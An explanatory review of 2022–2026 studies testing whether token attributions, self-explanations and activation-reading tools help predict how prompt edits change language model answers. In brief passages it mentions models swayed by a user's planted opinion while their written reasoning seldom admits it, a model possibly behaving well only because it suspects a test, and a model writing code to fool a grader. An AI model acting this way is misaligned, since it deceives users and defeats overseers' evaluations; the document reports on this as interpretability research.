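Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance. If the explanation changed whether a prediction was correct in 15% of 700 cases, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{0.15/700}$, or 1.5 points. The study also had no group that answered twice without an explanation, so some of the gain may come from thinking about the question again.

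Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations made people feel they understood the model but did not make them much better at predicting its output.

The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, an explanation that mentioned a programme of free school lunches for eligible students helped with a question about who is guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped less when the follow-up changed a condition they had not addressed. Some also misled volunteers. One volunteer read that other jobs are more dangerous than delivering mail and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. The inference was reasonable, but it led the volunteer to replace a correct guess with a wrong one.

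### Language models as predictors

Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors, which seemed to benefit far more. Accuracy rose by an average of 30 to 32 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the predictor and 15 to 16 points with the stronger GPT-4.1.

Much of this gain comes from the scoring. Unlike the volunteers, the language models could decline to guess, and declining counted as a wrong answer:

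$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of questions guessed} \times \text{accuracy on those questions}$$

In one typical condition, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups that GPT-4 had written, with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning as the explanation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions guessed | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Accuracy as scored | 66.0% | 80.9% |

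The explanation mainly made the predictor guess more often. If the predictor had answered by coin toss whenever it declined to guess, the explanation would have raised its accuracy from 77.6% to 85.0%, a gain of 7 points instead of 15.

Language models are also imperfect stand-ins for people. On the questions that both answered, their predictions matched the volunteers' about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An explanation that improves a language model's predictions therefore may not help a person.

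### Attributions put into words

Five months later, the same two researchers used this approach to compare attributions with self-explanations. They computed the attributions with MExGen, a method for models that write their answers, described in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025). LIME and SHAP explain numerical outputs, so MExGen converts the written answer into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, it uses the average log probability of the tokens in the original answer. Otherwise it measures how similar the model's answer to an altered input is to the original answer.

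MExGen first drops whole sentences from the text and scores them by the effect on this number. It then splits only the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and repeats the process, so that long texts don't require too many model runs.

In deletion tests, MExGen outperformed another adaptation of SHAP in seven of eight model-dataset combinations. It also did better than models that ranked the parts of their own input by importance, although its lead over the large model DeepSeek-V3 was small on one dataset. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners, but asked them only which explanations seemed more accurate and which they preferred. Neither the deletion tests nor the survey measured whether the scores help anyone predict a model's answer to a changed input.

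*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reported that test in June 2026. The researchers drew 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes questions whose answers are not in the passage. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage, and the first served as the original input and the second as the changed input. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered both questions, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to the second.

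The researchers turned the attributions into sentences with fixed templates. For the question of who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, one explanation named "Arthur", from the name Arthur Woolf, as the most important token. Another quoted the whole sentence about Woolf's engine, and a third did both. A language model wrote a fourth, smoother version from the same material. For the self-explanations, the model wrote either step-by-step reasoning before answering or a justification afterwards.

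The table gives the gain in percentage points. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the model's answer exactly, apart from details such as capitalisation.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top sentence and token, rewritten | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
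| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

For Llama, the researchers also replaced the top-ranked sentence with a random one from the passage. The gain fell from 16.9 points to an average of 4.5, so the choice of sentence mattered. Random tokens helped about as little as the top-ranked ones.

### Information about the passage or about the model

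The sentence that MExGen selects could help the predictor by showing it part of the passage, which has little to do with the model. In the method's description, the predictor reads the original input, which includes the passage. But the prompts printed in the paper contain only the two questions, the model's answer and, in the second phase, the explanation. If those prompts are complete, the predictor sees none of the passage except what the explanation quotes.

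One of the paper's examples offers some support for this. The second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would answer "1890". A predictor that could see the passage would be unlikely to invent a date. In its reasoning about the first question, the model had stated that the passage does not mention the Office of Eastern Medicine. Given this reasoning, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Any competent reader could have written the same reasoning, because it describes the passage.

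The random-sentence comparison doesn't rule out this explanation. The top-ranked sentence will often answer the first question, and SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions closely resemble answerable ones, so both questions in a pair may concern the same sentence. A random sentence is less likely to be relevant to the second question. Showing the predictor the whole passage in both phases would be a better control, because a quoted sentence could then help only by indicating what the model relied on.

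A second experiment in the paper comes close to this control. The researchers trained a small model to imitate the answers of each of the three larger models, with or without also training it on the explanations. At test time the small model read the passage and the second question. Training on the top-ranked sentences changed its accuracy by −1.0, 0.0 and 0.2 points for the three larger models. Training on the step-by-step reasoning raised it by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. The experiment tested learning from explanations rather than reading them, but the sentences did not measurably help a model that could see the passage.

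Missing text cannot fully explain the advantage of sentences over tokens, however. The explanation with both the top sentence and the top token contains the same sentence, yet for Llama its gain was only about half that of the top sentence alone. The choice of predictor mattered even more. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from Llama's top sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the gain from Llama's reasoning fell only from 24.0 to 17.9. The large advantage of sentences over tokens may therefore be partly specific to GPT-5-mini.

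The near-zero result for tokens is also weak evidence about realistic edits to a document, because only the question changed. The passage stayed the same, so no highlighted word was replaced. Knowing that "Arthur" was the most important token for one question does not help with a different question, even if the attribution is accurate. The predictor also saw only one token instead of a full set of scores, though the average gain was still small with three tokens. In the hand-built tests by Ye and colleagues, token scores did help predict the effect of changing the text. The two results are compatible because the studies made different kinds of changes.

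### Self-explanations of newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided the problem of the missing passage by using inputs that fit in a few sentences. A typical input describes a patient's age, sex, chest pain and test results, and the model has to say whether the patient has heart disease. For other inputs, the question is whether an employee will soon leave a company or whom a self-driving car should spare. The changed input is a similar case that differs in a few details. The study used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets, 18 models to explain and five language models as predictors.

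Because predictors with high initial accuracy have less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, which removed about a third of the errors (a normalised gain of 9.55 / 27.5, or 35%). Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. It was lowest for the smallest Qwen and Gemma models, but among closed models it was not consistently higher for larger ones.

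The normalised gain varied widely by topic. It was 43% on the diabetes data but only 6% on the self-driving car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictions worse there, with a normalised gain of −30%.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course again. For between 6% and 15% of pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

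Randomness in a model's answers makes some prediction errors unavoidable. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect for two models by running each question many times. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have a normalised gain of 78%, compared with the 36% gain from the model's explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

Part of the gain may come from correcting predictors' tendency to expect the model's answer to change. When the answer had stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. Mayne and colleagues see this reduction as a further benefit of explanations. But an explanation that argues for the original answer might reduce these errors simply by making a predictor more inclined to repeat that answer.

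The studies differ on whether reasoning is more useful than a separate explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, reasoning was far more useful than a justification written after the answer. Hong and Roth had found almost no difference between the two. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanation addressed to the user was more useful than the raw reasoning.

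The studies count different things as reasoning, which could explain much of this. In the SQuAD study, the reasoning was a note of about 30 words that cited evidence from the passage, which would especially help a predictor without the passage. The raw reasoning of the Qwen 3 models averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for their explanations, so the predictor had to find the relevant part.

### Choosing the changed inputs

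The way inputs are changed can affect how much explanations improve prediction accuracy as much as the explanations themselves do. When Hong and Roth used GPT-4.1 to predict GPT-4's answers, seeing GPT-4's reasoning raised accuracy by 23 points for questions with a changed quantity and by 1 point for questions with added facts, even though the explanations were the same. With added facts, the predictor was already right 82% of the time without an explanation.

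Mayne and colleagues describe three ways in which a badly chosen set of changed inputs can invalidate an evaluation.

Many earlier tests changed only one concept at a time, so they cannot show whether an explanation captures interactions between facts.

**The changes are irrelevant or incoherent.** Inserting random words rarely affects anything an explanation would mention. Changing one fact can contradict another. An automatic method that Mayne and colleagues tried produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later, and an executive with a monthly salary below $3,000. A model's response to such a case may reflect the contradiction. The edit that changed the nationality of a West German aerospace agency astronaut to French has the same weakness.

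The changed questions test knowledge outside the explanation. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. If the changed question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor has to guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation could not have been expected to mention.

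To avoid these problems, Mayne and colleagues took most of their changed inputs from real records. They first sorted numbers such as age into ranges, then looked for records that differed from the original in at most two features. They kept only cases with at least ten similar records and a reasonable balance of correct answers. Since each record describes a real case, its details are likely to fit together. (The employee records are synthetic, and the researchers generated the car dilemmas by program.)

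By these criteria, the question pairs from SQuAD are a poor test. The second question can be about any fact in the passage, so predicting the answer depends mostly on reading the passage, much as the dollar-bill question depends on knowing weights. Several of the pragmatic perturbations have a similar problem. To predict whether a model will answer that a cheetah could outrun a sports car, one needs to know what speed the model assigns to sports cars.

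The objection to small changes is less convincing for token attributions, because readers of a heat map usually want to know what happens if one highlighted word changes. A good set of inputs would include two changes, each made alone and both made together, as in the four texts that Ye and colleagues made for each yes/no question.

Similar records are also much harder to find among documents than in tables, where two patients can differ in a single feature. Two Wikipedia articles almost never differ in only one fact. Mayne and colleagues therefore used a language model to edit the inputs in a small test on questions about social stereotypes, and instructed it to keep the situations possible. The normalised gain was 9% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B, far below their averages of about 35% on the main datasets. It is unclear whether the edits, the format or the sensitive subject caused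 the drop.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

If an explanation helps because it describes a particular model, another model's explanation should help less. Two of the studies tested this by swapping explanations between models.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answers from the reasoning of the other two models. The gains ranged from 16 to 23 points and averaged 19.6, about nine tenths of the 21.5-point average gain from each model's own reasoning.

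Mayne and colleagues used a stricter version. They borrowed an explanation only from a model of a different family that had given the same original answer, and they excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation. The table shows the normalised gain for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Borrowed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
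| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than those from other models in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. But explanations from other models still provided 88% to 95% of the gain, very close to the share in the SQuAD study, which used different data, models and scoring.

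The shared part of the gain is hard to interpret. Some of it may come from general information about the task, such as which symptoms usually indicate heart disease. But models that learned from similar data may also decide in similar ways, in which case one model's explanation partly describes how another decides. Swapping explanations cannot distinguish these possibilities when both models also give the same answer to the changed input.

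Cases in which the models give different answers are more informative. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's listed low pay, a junior position, age and education. The changed input gave the employee more education and a longer time at the company, and the two models then gave different answers. All five predictors were right when they read the explanation from the model they were predicting and wrong when they read the other model's. Mayne and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. A test made up only of such cases would measure what an explanation reveals about a particular model, and it could compare token attributions with self-explanations by the same measure.

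## Naturally occurring failures of language models

Mayne and colleagues could take most of their changed inputs from existing records, but a developer whose model has just given a wrong answer rarely has a second case to compare it with. The developer has a prompt and a bad response, and has to work out which part of the prompt to change. Token attribution seems well suited to this because it needs only one input and ranks its parts. In 2026, researchers tested explanation methods on behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

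### Why one token and not another

A language model picks each token from tens of thousands of candidates. The chosen token's score reflects everything that made it suitable, including grammar, so attributing that score to the input mixes many reasons together. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input usually attributes the most to the last word, "from". This explains why the verb ends in "-ing" but not why the model chose "barking" over other verbs.

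A contrastive attribution explains the difference between the chosen token and a named alternative. Compared with "crying", "barking" owes its lead to "dog". Compared with "walking", it owes its lead to "stop". Most scoring methods can be adapted by replacing the output $F$ with a difference between two outputs. For occlusion, with $\ell_t$ and $\ell_f$ for the model's raw scores (logits) of the chosen token and the alternative, the score of token $i$ is

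$$s_i = \bigl[\ell_t(x) - \ell_f(x)\bigr] - \bigl[\ell_t(x_{\setminus i}) - \ell_f(x_{\setminus i})\bigr]$$

Yin and Neubig tested whether this helps people. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw an input and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 gave a higher probability. The model was wrong in half the cases. Each row of the table covers 800 guesses.

| Explanation | All cases | Model right | Model wrong |
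|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Occlusion | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Occlusion, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% |

Yin and Neubig report that contrastive explanations did significantly better than ordinary ones, but the gain was only about 1.5 points. More importantly, when the model was wrong, the students remained close to chance (50%) whichever explanation they had. Their task was also to guess the model's output for the input they were shown, which is easier than predicting how an edit to that input would change the output.

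### From benchmark failures to token pairs

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, from April 2026, applies the idea to mistakes on four standard benchmarks. The researchers used AttnLRP to divide up the difference

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{correct token})$$

among the tokens of the prompt and of the response so far. A token with a positive score favours the mistake, and one with a negative score favours the correct alternative.

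| Benchmark | Task | Model that failed | Average length in tokens | Failures | Share with a clean token pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks with tools | Qwen3-4B | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

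The models are small because the researchers had limited computing power. Most of the work went into finding the two tokens to compare. Four large language models each proposed the first token at which a response went wrong, and people checked each token that at least two models proposed. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that put the response back on a correct course when substituted. They searched the failing model's ten most likely tokens, then those of a larger model from the same family, and finally chose one by hand. They also required $\Delta\ell$ to be above 1, which means that the model gave the wrong token more than 2.7 times the probability of the correct one.

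On IFEval and GAIA2, the researchers excluded about two thirds of all failures because they could not find a suitable alternative token. On EvalPlus, the most common obstacle was identifying which token was wrong. The remaining failures each depend on a single token, unlike those where the response goes wrong gradually over several sentences or the model lacks the necessary skill. The results below therefore cover only between a sixth and two fifths of failures, and these are favourable cases for token attribution.

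### What people saw in the heat maps

One IFEval prompt asks for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls," and so broke the rule. In the heat map for the choice of a comma over "and", the word "commas" in the prompt did not have the negative score that would be expected if the instruction had made the comma less likely. For the larger Qwen3-4B, the word had a clearly negative score.

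A coding example shows the opposite problem. The task was to return the even digits between two numbers, $a$ and $b$, given in either order. Qwen3-0.6B started its loop at $a$ instead of the smaller number. The heat map gave a high score to an earlier "(a" in the text, which was irrelevant to where the loop should start.

Two of the researchers sorted the clean cases by whether the heat map made the failure clear. It did in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, and the usual diagnosis was that a relevant word had too little influence. When the heat map did not help, they traced how relevance passed between tokens from layer to layer. This sometimes revealed a late change, as in one case where evidence for the correct token grew sharply in layer 16 but evidence for the wrong token overtook it in later layers.

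Many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained even then. In one, the model had written that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is approximately 1.4, then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. A heat map could show that the model used both 1.0175 and 20, but not what it did wrong with them.

These results depend on the judgement of two people who knew the right answer. To call a score too low, they had to decide how high it should have been, much as Ye and colleagues had to decide which words ought to matter. Before discussing their criteria, the two readers agreed on whether a case was explained 71% of the time for IFEval, 50% for MATH and 47% for EvalPlus. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of a further set of EvalPlus cases. This shows that they had learned to apply the same criteria, but they could still agree on a wrong explanation. A stricter test would mix in heat maps with shuffled scores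 and measure how often readers find a convincing explanation in those too.

The itinerary example can be interpreted in more than one way. The main text describes the small model as giving too little weight to "commas", while an appendix praises AttnLRP for giving high importance to "not allowed" and "commas" in what appears to be the same case. These descriptions can both be correct if the scores were large but positive, meaning that the ban on commas made a comma more likely. A developer would respond to that problem differently than to an instruction that had too little effect.

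It is also unclear how many heat maps the readers examined. The percentages imply about 55 clean IFEval cases, but an appendix refers to "all 21".

The researchers also compared models of different sizes on the same IFEval failures. In the larger models, which corrected most of the mistakes, the scores shifted towards negative values, and they take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. Part of the shift follows from the method, because the scores approximately sum to $\Delta\ell$, which becomes negative when a model prefers the correct token. The instruction's own score went from non-negative to clearly negative, which is more informative because other parts of the text could have accounted for the change in $\Delta\ell$.

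### Masking the highest-scoring tokens

In a test on 60 failures from all four benchmarks, the researchers masked tokens in order of their attribution scores until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP, and 3.7 with plain gradients, which failed in two cases.

The paper calls these cases fixed, although the new first choice could also be a wrong token. The comparison doesn't include masking random tokens, so it doesn't show how easily masking arbitrary tokens would have removed the mistake. It does show that the LRP scores were more efficient than gradients at identifying tokens the mistake depended on.

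The researchers suggest from this that developers could use heat maps to decide which part of a prompt to rewrite. Rewriting part of a prompt is a realistic edit, and guiding it would be a good use of attribution if it works. But masking a word changes the input differently from rewording an instruction. To test the suggestion, someone would have to rewrite the highlighted parts of many prompts, rewrite other parts of the same prompts for comparison, and count how often each kind of change leads to a correct response.

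### High scores on indents and punctuation

In that study's heat maps, the researchers greyed out special tokens before scaling the colours, because the marker that opens every input often gets a very large score although it has no content. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, found a similar pattern in October, with high scores on ordinary spaces, line breaks and punctuation. They left these tokens in and investigated what the tokens do.

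The prompts describe moral conflicts from an online forum and ask whether the author is in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user adds "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The researchers wrote this cue but did not train the models to follow it. The cue lowered the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B from 76.2% to 72.6% and that of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5%. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the cue. A keyword search found that Gemma acknowledged it in 4 of 500 responses and DeepSeek in 113.

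Im and colleagues looked for where the suggestion took effect by running the model on the same response after each version of the prompt. This gave two sets of probabilities for every next token in the response. They then trained a small network to make the model behave as it would after the other prompt. The network adds a correction to the model's activations (the numbers it computes) at each token in the middle layer. Integrated Gradients scores each token position by its correction's share of the resulting improvement.

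These scores differ from ordinary token attributions, which concern the words that enter the model at the first layer, where the activations at an indent contain information only about the indent itself. By the middle layer, the model may have copied information between positions. A high score on an indent therefore means that correcting the activations at that position helps to imitate the other prompt.

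Im and colleagues list the tokens that occurred most often among the top 5% of scores in each response. If scores were unrelated to the kind of token, about 5% of each token's occurrences would be in the top 5%. In Gemma, the share was 29.5% for an indent of four spaces, 23.3% for the asterisks that mark bold text and 23.1% for a blank line. The word "wrong", which appears in the question, also reached 29.5%. The pattern was weaker in DeepSeek, where full stops (5.3%) and commas (4.3%) were on the list only because they are common. The high shares there were for words such as "wrong" (34.1%), "user" (28.0%) and "author" (22.8%).

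The researchers checked the scores by removing corrections one at a time and measuring the effects. For each response, they tested the five highest-scoring corrections and five chosen at random. The median rank correlation between the scores and the effects was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 when they used only the size of the correction. The correlation was lower in a smaller sample that included every token.

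They also tested the original models without the added network. They replaced the activations at the question and at the filler tokens with those from the run with the other prompt, and measured how much of the difference between the two sets of probabilities disappeared:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{difference after the replacement}}{\text{difference before}}$$

The replacement removed 16.2% of the suggestion's effect on the probabilities in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, leaving more than 80% in both. This was several times more than replacing the same number of random tokens removed. Filler tokens contributed more in Gemma, and the question contributed more in DeepSeek. In one selected DeepSeek example, the replacement moved up to 15 percentage points of probability from "B" to "A", the letters that stood for the two verdicts. In other selected examples, it changed the wording, such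 as whether an apology showed that the author felt "guilt" or was "suspicious".

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gives independent evidence that such positions can matter. It reports that large models compute intermediate steps of a calculation at meaningless filler tokens, such as rows of dots. Copying the activations at these tokens from one example into another made the first example's answer much more likely in the second. A high attribution score on a space or a dot therefore isn't necessarily an error in the method.

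A reader still can't turn that score into a sensible edit. Replacing four spaces with two would not remove the user's opinion from the prompt, and the indents are in the model's own response, which the user does not write. The edit that matters is deleting or reversing the suggestion, and a score on an indent doesn't identify that edit. Im and colleagues knew which edit to study because they had made it before computing any scores.

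Such scores are more useful to someone who can examine the model's activations, because they indicate where to look for information missing from the written reasoning and where to intervene to test whether it matters. Someone who can see only the text could check whether the formatting itself matters by asking for the response in plain paragraphs and comparing the answers. If the answer depends on the suggestion as much as before, the indents probably held information that the model can also store elsewhere.

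### Testing edits on thousands of odd responses

The most extensive study of naturally occurring behaviour starts with the edits. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe an automated procedure called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. They developed it in a research programme at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It has four steps:

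1. Run the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes/no question that decides whether a given response shows the behaviour.
3. Have an investigating agent make 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, it collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
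4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and discard weak investigations.

In one investigation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script of about 50 lines. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses. The table gives the results of further edits.

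| Edit | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Names changed to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Names changed to "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" changed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Comment added that explains what each parameter does | 73% |
| Prompt asks the model to find bugs | 43% |
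| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

A heat map that highlighted "max" and "min" would have pointed to the right words, but it would have left out much of what the table contains. The effect of changing the names depends on the new names, since "upper" and "lower" preserve most of the error and "multiplier" and "offset" remove nearly all of it. The two names also work together. If "a", "b" and "offset" all count as neutral names, the interaction coefficient is

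$$87 - 17 - 7 + 3 = 66 \text{ percentage points}$$

Shapley values computed from the same four rates would be 37 points for "max" and 47 for "min". Changing either name alone removes at least 70 of the 84 points of error, but a reader of the Shapley values might conclude that it removes only about half. This is close to the AND model of the two films, but here the model is real and a programmer might well make these edits.

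Each investigation also produces a written explanation, but Karvonen and colleagues don't assume it is true. The report on this case, for example, rejects the idea that Gemma was reluctant to point out a bug, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate.

### Claims with known answers

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into a test for explanation methods. From each investigation they took up to four claims that a specific edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They left out claims with effects in between, such as the 44-point effect of asking Gemma for bugs.

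The wide gap makes the labels less likely to be wrong by chance. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 13 points, so a change of 15 points may be due to chance, while one of 50 almost certainly reflects a real effect. However, the gap also excludes moderate effects from the test. The false claims are still plausible, because the agent had thought each of those edits was worth trying.

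Three filters removed further claims about behaviour with a vague cause, edits whose effect did not recur when another agent made them from a description, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained, partly because the researchers also balanced true and false claims.

### Three tools that read activations

As in the two-phase studies, a language model predicted the outcomes with and without help. It always saw the conversation and the proposed edit. It could also use one of three tools up to five times:

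- An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in a passage of text.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features with short labels.

The table gives the AUC for claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is chance.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
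| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same for a second model and for the unfiltered claims, and it didn't change after another Claude model searched overnight for better ways to use the tools.

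With Claude Opus 4.8 as the predictor, each tool changed the verdict on 8% to 16% of claims, mostly towards "no effect", which improved accuracy on false claims and reduced it on true ones. In one conversation, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name was the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and changing that default stopped Gemma from looking up "xqc". The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default did not matter.

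Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output usually covered both the feature to be edited and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

CHIVE did not test token attribution, so it can't show that attribution fails on these claims. The predictors could only read from the model under study, because a tool that changes the prompt or the activations would come close to running the experiment whose outcome they had to predict. This rule excludes occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which run the model on altered texts. Gradient times input and LRP seem to comply, since they need only the original text, but the researchers did not include them. A token attribution at least connects each part of the input with the output, which the descriptions rarely did. It might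 have highlighted "xqc" in the default setting, but this is untested.

The study does raise the standard for such a test, because a capable model that only reads the conversation already predicts the effect of an edit fairly well. A heat map helps only if it improves on those predictions. Ye and colleagues compared attributions with the majority guess and the model's confidence, but not with the predictions of a competent reader of the question and its text.

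Token scores also can't identify some of the causes that CHIVE found. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A high score for the title would have seemed to confirm that popularity was the reason.

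Im and colleagues respond to the negative result by arguing that their work shows how activations can complement written reasoning. But they began with pairs of prompts whose difference they knew, and tested their hypothesis by changing activations. Their success therefore doesn't contradict the failure of tools that had to predict an edit's effect without running it.

### Why test predictions that anyone could check

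Predicting these outcomes has no practical value in itself, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a proxy for the questions where developers most need interpretability tools, which are those they can't check any other way. One example is whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. If a tool fails on questions of the same form with known answers, it deserves less trust on these harder ones. This argument holds only to the extent that the causes prompt edits can reveal overlap with the causes developers want to find.

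In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues concede that most of the behaviours in CHIVE are simpler than those Anthropic uses the tools for, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. A commenter on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, apparently the co-author Samuel Marks, calls the test fair but not the strongest case for interpretability. Every behaviour in it depends on something in the prompt that an editor can change. By contrast, it is very hard to make a test of dangerous behaviour so realistic that a model would not detect that it was a test. Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless advise readers to treat causal claims from these tools only as suggestive evidence.

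Token attribution can be checked on cases much closer to its real use. A heat map scores words in the prompt, and a developer can usually change those words and run the model again. The scores are useful in practice if they reduce the number of edits the developer has to try. A CHIVE investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, not counting runs of the model under study, so the scores may save little on a short prompt.

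Karvonen and colleagues also doubt that thinking of possible causes is the hard part. They tested this on four behaviours whose causes a larger team, including three of them, had already found with a natural-language autoencoder. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five guesses at its cause. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. If this holds more widely, a method that only suggests "max" and "min" adds little compared with one that predicts which of several plausible edits will work.

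### Training models on the claims

The experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own conversation, asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to give the answer measured in the experiment. They did this with Qwen3-8B, using investigations by Claude, and with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which investigated itself. They trained each model on between 36,000 and 41,000 claims.

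Both models improved substantially on claims from new investigations and came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. This also held for conversations from an automated safety-testing tool that had contributed no training data.

A harder test used kinds of cues that the training had not targeted. In one set of questions, users gave their opinion on who was in the wrong in a forum post. In the other, a multiple-choice question came with a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer. The model had to predict whether its answer would change without the cue. In each set, the cue changed the model's answer in half of the cases, so the accuracy can be calculated from the published error rates.

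| Model under study | Cue | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
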